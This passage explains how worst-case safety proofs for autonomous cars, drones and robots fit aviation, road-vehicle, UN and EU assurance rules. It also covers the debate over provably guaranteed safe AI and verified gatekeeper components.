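u = (1 − σ) × main command + σ × backup command

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as danger increases. Jäger and colleagues warn that a blend is hard to prove safe because the two commands can cancel each other out. If the main controller steers left around a post and the backup steers right, the average goes straight into it.

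No backup can guarantee safety outside the robust safe set, but one may still succeed. For example, if there is no gust, full correction brings the balancing robot from a lean of 1.6 degrees back to 1.2. When no planned action passes the check, the robots in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* try four options in order: stopping, reversing to the last state with an acceptable action, searching again with more candidates, and asking a human operator to take over.

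An aircraft can't simply stop in mid-air, and the safest response may destroy it. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center that must stay within a permitted area. If it crosses the boundary, the protection system ends the flight so that the drone doesn't fly over a populated area.

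## What do assurance requirements ask for, and how much of it does the guarantee supply?

A manufacturer usually has to convince an authority that a driverless car or passenger aircraft is safe enough before selling it. A proof of robust satisfaction can support that case, but how much other evidence it replaces depends on the rules. Aviation has had written conditions for replacing tests with proofs since 2011. The newest rules for driverless cars require a structured safety argument but largely let the manufacturer choose the evidence.

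### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities in the US and Europe accept DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software meets its requirements. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published it in 2011 together with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Each piece of software gets a level, from E if its failure would have no effect on safety to A if its failure could be catastrophic. The level determines how many objectives the manufacturer must meet, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A.

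Much of the work is testing the code and then checking how thoroughly the tests exercised it. Suppose a line of code gives a warning if the aircraft is low and descending. At level A, the tests must include cases where changing only whether the aircraft is low changes the result, and cases where changing only whether it is descending does.

The supplement DO-333 sets the conditions under which a proof can replace some of this work. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the analysis must be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. The manufacturer must also justify every assumption behind the proof. Such a proof can replace most tests of whether the code meets its requirements. The manufacturer can then replace the usual check of test coverage with other checks, for example that the set of requirements is complete and that the code contains nothing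 unintended. Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs for the A380 before DO-333 existed.

DO-333 doesn't let a proof replace all tests on the aircraft's own computer. The proof relies on a description of how the processor behaves, and only a test can reveal that the description is wrong.

A proof of robust satisfaction is also about more than software. The drone from the previous section has to start its recovery at 111.75 metres to stay below 120. A DO-333 proof could show that the code starts the recovery at that height, but the height itself comes from assumptions about how fast the drone can climb and how quickly it responds. Engineers have to justify those assumptions at the system level, before they write the software's requirements, so DO-178C doesn't cover them.

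### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C works poorly for neural networks because it requires engineers to trace code back to requirements. A network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of trained parameters, none of which individually corresponds to a requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compared existing aerospace standards with how engineers develop machine learning, and set out what a new standard would need.

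A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing that standard, which will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. In August 2025, slides from SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. As of early December 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, so manufacturers don't yet have a finished standard of this kind to follow.

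The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its own guidance in the meantime. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. The paper asks for evidence about the training data, the training process and the finished model, including whether small changes to the input can cause large changes in the output. In November 2025, EASA put a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness out for consultation.

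Formal methods can supply evidence on that last point. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined this use in a 2023 report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. But proving that a network's output is stable near a recorded image doesn't show that the recorded images represent the weather and airports an aircraft will encounter. Manufacturers can avoid part of this problem by leaving the network unverified and applying the strict requirements to a monitor and backup, as ASTM F3269 allows.

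### Standards for road vehicles

For cars, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. Manufacturers who follow ISO 21448 reduce the risk from hazardous situations they know about and search for ones they don't. They can combine analysis, simulation and road tests to do both.

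A worst-case proof helps most with known situations. Once a designer has identified hard braking by the lead car as a hazard, a proof can cover every braking pattern within the limit. The proof can't reveal a hazard that the designer left out of the model, so it doesn't replace the search for unknown situations.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a full assurance case for an autonomous vehicle and an independent assessment of that case. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, one of the critics of fixed braking limits mentioned earlier. The standard lists many topics the case must address but doesn't prescribe a method or a pass mark. A manufacturer can therefore use a proof as evidence, provided it also defends the proof's assumptions.

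UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. A car-following system could count how often a lead car brakes harder than 10 m/s². If the count exceeds its threshold, the manufacturer has to revise the argument, even if nobody has crashed.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving. There are two parallel texts because countries approve cars in different ways. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, described in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), takes effect through national law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

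Regulation No. 185 isn't yet in force. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported an expected wait of only about a month.

The rules require an automated car to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the manufacturer must support this with a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, which the authority reviews. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on this case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on tests with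 fixed pass marks.

A proof could therefore serve as evidence in the safety case, but it can't replace the audit of the manufacturer's safety management or the monitoring after sale. It also doesn't compare the car with a human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a UK proposal from May 2026 that manufacturers should explain how they apply the human benchmark. They could model a reference driver or assess the car's behaviour directly.

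### What EU law requires of a car that follows another

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in. The European Commission (2026) has since amended parts of the regulation.

This requirement restricts the choice that IEEE 2846 leaves open. A designer who assumes that lead cars brake at no more than 6 m/s² may have a valid proof, but that proof omits a case the law covers, in which the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² on a dry road.

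For situations the regulation doesn't list, manufacturers choose their own parameters and must support them with evidence such as recorded driving and accident data. Values for critical situations shouldn't be limited to those already in a database, so the largest sideways speed among 73 recorded cyclists would be a poor bound under the regulation as well as statistically.

The regulation accepts several kinds of hazard analysis "or any similar process", so a manufacturer could include a reachability analysis in its documentation. The approval authority then checks the argument and tests the vehicle on a track and in traffic. The regulation doesn't allow simulation to replace the required physical tests. There is no stronger case for replacing them with a proof based on the same equations as the simulator.

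The law also requires the car to detect when it is about to leave its permitted conditions, called its operational design domain. At the boundary it must bring itself to a safe stop, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². If a designer's proof holds only on dry roads, recognizing rain therefore becomes part of the safety case.

### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this.

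The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. That law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as toys and watercraft.

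Article 15 won't apply directly to most cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

For an autonomous boat, a proof of robust satisfaction would be good evidence of resilience to the currents and sensor errors it covers. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. But a manufacturer can't tell from the words "as resilient as possible" whether tolerating a current of 0.3 metres per second is enough. The manufacturer also needs separate evidence of cybersecurity, because the proof doesn't cover an attacker who alters the boat's software.

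### An argument for the car-following controller

None of these rules treats a proof as a complete safety case. The claim "the car never hits the lead car" illustrates what else is necessary. As before, both cars travel at 30 m/s, the follower reacts within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² or more, and the lead car brakes at no more than 10 m/s². The proof shows that a gap of 69.6 metres is enough.

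The claim about the real car depends on six steps. The last column gives a defeater for each step, meaning a reason to doubt it until someone answers the objection.

| Step | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The specification captures the hazard | Hazard analysis and independent review of the formula G (g > 0) | A ladder sticks out 1.5 metres behind the lead van, but the sensor measures the gap to the van's doors |
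| 2. The model covers the real vehicle | Braking tests with worn tyres, full loads and hot brakes | After a long descent, the brakes manage only 4 m/s² |
| 3. The disturbance set covers reality | Tyre physics, recorded braking, tests of sensor error, and monitoring after sale | The lead car hits a stationary lorry |
| 4. The proof is sound | A proof that a small, well-tested program can check | The verification program rounds a number in the unsafe direction |
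| 5. The code matches the model | Proofs or tests of the code, and timing measurements on the car's own computer | The computer sometimes takes 0.7 seconds to respond |
| 6. The response outside the bounds is acceptable | Tests and simulations with lead cars that brake harder than the limit | The car keeps braking at 5 m/s² when it could brake harder |

The robustness result settles the fourth step almost completely. If a proof checker accepts the argument, the remaining doubt is about the checker, which other people can inspect. This helps because hand calculations can be wrong, as with the stopping-distance formula that misses collisions between moving cars.

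Engineers still have to show that the disturbance set covers reality, but the proof reduces this to supporting the claim that lead cars don't brake harder than 10 m/s². Anyone with recordings of traffic can try to refute that claim. Without the proof, engineers would have to support a much less specific one, such as "the car copes with sudden braking", which depends on how the lead driver brakes, for how long and in what order.

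The disturbance tolerance also helps engineers decide which data to collect. A follower that keeps 80 metres back is safe even if the lead car brakes at 13 m/s², so its manufacturer doesn't need to find out how often cars brake at 11 or 12 m/s². If the follower keeps only 69.6 metres back, the manufacturer does need that data.

A failure in one of the other steps can make the guarantee inapplicable even when the proof is correct. If hot brakes reduce the follower's deceleration to 4 m/s², the gap it needs rises from 69.6 to 94.4 metres. If the computer takes 0.7 seconds to respond, the gap rises to 79.8 metres. In both cases the theorem remains true, but it applies to a car that brakes harder or responds faster than the real one.

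For the last step, suppose the lead car hits a lorry and stops dead 69.6 metres ahead. The follower then isn't guaranteed to avoid a crash. In the worst case, it hits the lead car at 76 km/h if it brakes at 5 m/s², and at 40 km/h if it brakes at 8 m/s². That difference could decide whether the passengers survive, but the proof gives no reason to prefer one to the other because both cases are outside its assumptions.

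### From a proof to a failure rate

Regulators often express safety targets as rates. In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure should normally happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. For automated vehicles, the European Commission suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation.

A worst-case proof contains no probabilities, but engineers can connect it to such a target. If every assumption holds during an hour of driving, the theorem rules out a collision in that hour. A collision is therefore possible only if at least one assumption fails:

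P(violation) ≤ P(the disturbance leaves D) + P(another assumption fails)

This holds even if the failures are related. Heavy rain might weaken the brakes and disrupt the radar in the same hour, but adding the two probabilities counts that hour twice, so the sum can only overstate the risk.

If recordings show only that lead cars exceed the braking limit less than once in a million hours, the right-hand side of the inequality can't be shown to be below 10⁻⁶, however certain everything else is. For a target of 10⁻⁹, that bound is a thousand times too high, and a better theorem prover wouldn't lower it.

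The true collision rate may be far lower, so the manufacturer has three ways to continue. It can collect more data, but by the 3/N rule it would need about three billion hours without an exceedance. It can enlarge D until exceedances are rarer, but a follower that allows for a lead car stopping dead needs a gap of 114.6 metres. Or it can show that most exceedances are harmless, using

P(violation) ≤ P(D exceeded) × P(violation if D is exceeded) + P(another assumption fails)

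To reach 10⁻⁹ this way, no more than one exceedance in a thousand may end in a collision, and even that leaves no allowance for the other assumptions failing. Evidence for this fraction has to come from testing how the car behaves when disturbances exceed their bounds.

The European target is easier to reach because it is a limit on deaths. Suppose one exceedance in 20 causes a collision and one collision in ten kills somebody. An exceedance rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour then leads to 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, or 5% of the target. A fleet of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have 400 exceedances, 20 collisions and two deaths a year. Both fractions are invented, and a manufacturer would need data to support its own.

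Some assumptions don't have an hourly failure rate. A coding mistake, for example, is either present from the first hour or absent throughout. If engineers are 99.9% sure that the code matches the model, the remaining 0.1% doubt applies to every hour at once, and putting it into the inequality gives a bound of 10⁻³. They can improve this bound only by estimating how often the car would crash if the code were wrong, which again requires counting hours on the road. DO-178C avoids this problem because it calls for more rigorous work at higher levels and doesn't assign the software a failure probability.

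### How practitioners use such evidence

In September 2024, representatives of six British regulators and safety bodies, including those for nuclear power, railways and aviation, met researchers to discuss autonomous inspection robots. According to their report, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, they expect a mixture of simulation, physical tests and real-world trials. They also want the assurance case to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, to cover both normal operation and fallback modes, and to show that the safety system is independent of the AI. A worst-case proof always includes its assumptions, because writing one requires choosing f, X0 and D.

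The hard part is noticing which assumptions are wrong. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched 20 years of literature for published examples of defeaters. They found only ten usable papers and sorted the defeaters into seven categories, including faulty logic, changed operating conditions, weak evidence and malicious attacks.

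Several of their drone examples are, in effect, problems with disturbance bounds. The wind may be stronger than the designers expected and drain the battery. The tests that established the maximum safe wind may have left out turbulence. In one example they classify as faulty logic, a flight is approved because the forecast gusts of 17.9 m/s are below the limit of 18 m/s. A controller with a proven tolerance of 18 m/s would have the same problem, because the forecast isn't accurate to a tenth of a metre per second.

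The seven categories may leave out important problems because there are so few public cases, and Gohar and colleagues warn that a fixed list can discourage people from thinking of new ones. The list is still a useful check for someone inclined to trust a proof they have just finished.

The record of a defeater also has to remain usable when staff and software change. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and concludes that engineers mostly record defeaters ad hoc. It proposes a standard card that meets 16 criteria. For the lead car's braking limit, the card might record who questioned it, the roads it applies to, how many exceedances would reopen the question, and the risk that remains after the fix. So far the evidence for the cards is two case studies by the team that designed them.

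In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) go further by linking the argument to the verification software. When a verification result changes, their program redraws the affected part of the assurance case. They also propose attaching monitors to individual claims. For example, if a recorded lead car brakes at 11 m/s², the monitor would reopen the claim about the disturbance set but not the proof. Engineers would then decide which other claims the change affects and repair them in an order based on cost and importance for safety.

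This would suit worst-case proofs well, because their assumptions are explicit enough for a program to monitor. But Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment. They demonstrated it on an illustrative scenario of a robot patrolling a nuclear store. The program updates the argument automatically for only one of the two verification tools they use.

Experience with hardware suggests why run-time monitoring matters. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm designed to grasp debris in space. Engineers wrote 20 precise requirements for the arm and checked them with proofs and run-time monitors. Some requirements that appeared to hold in simulation conflicted with the physical arm's limits.

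### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee far beyond cars and drones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who worked on the CLIPPER verification program described earlier.

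The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that people can check. In our notation, the world model is the equation f and the disturbance set D, and the specification is φ. The verifier may prove an upper limit on the probability of harm, since Dalrymple and colleagues don't insist on certainty.

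The main argument is that testing won't be enough for very capable or highly autonomous systems, because tests cover a limited number of situations and a failure in an untested one could be catastrophic. Another part of the argument is that society already asks for quantitative evidence about aircraft and nuclear power stations, so it has no reason to accept less for AI. People can also check a proof without understanding the system that wrote it.

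Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and its value in the physical world depends on the model. Two supporters of provable safety had suggested machines that provably can't make DNA for a dangerous virus. Dickson argues that proving this would require a model of what any DNA sequence does in a human body, which nobody has, and detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to get. He doesn't expect better AI to remove either obstacle soon.

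Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that the guarantee was always relative to a model, and that the model can be useful without being complete. Engineers can make the model conservative where they are uncertain, as they do when they choose a large D. The fair comparison is with the evidence people would otherwise rely on, today mostly tests.

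The car-following argument suggests that both sides are right about different steps. Ammann's reply works when a cautious model is still useful, as it is for braking, where tyre grip sets the limit and caution means keeping a longer gap. No comparable limit exists on how people might respond to a household robot that talks to them. If the set D allowed every human reaction, almost no specification could be satisfied, and justifying a smaller set would require evidence that nobody knows how to collect.

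Developments since 2024 have mostly helped with the proofs. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote computer-checked solutions to three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have become much better at such proofs since. This should make it easier to show that a proof is sound and that code matches a model, but it doesn't help establish how often lead cars brake harder than 10 m/s².

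Verifying the AI system directly has progressed more slowly, as the small networks in the 2026 verification competition show. It is more practical to prove the safety of a component that checks the AI's actions, as in the Simplex architecture. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British research programme that began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction, set out to develop verified "gatekeepers" of this type.

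Underwater robots show what the approach can do today. Farrell and colleagues describe a vehicle that uses sonar to follow pipes on the seabed, in currents its designers only partly know. Its engineers verified some properties of its neural networks and parts of the complete control loop, updated the reachable sets during the mission to allow for uncertainty, and put the results into a structured safety argument. Although the vehicle has one main task in one kind of environment, the engineers still needed simulations and run-time monitors. Farrell and colleagues consider the assurance of autonomous systems in general an unresolved problem.
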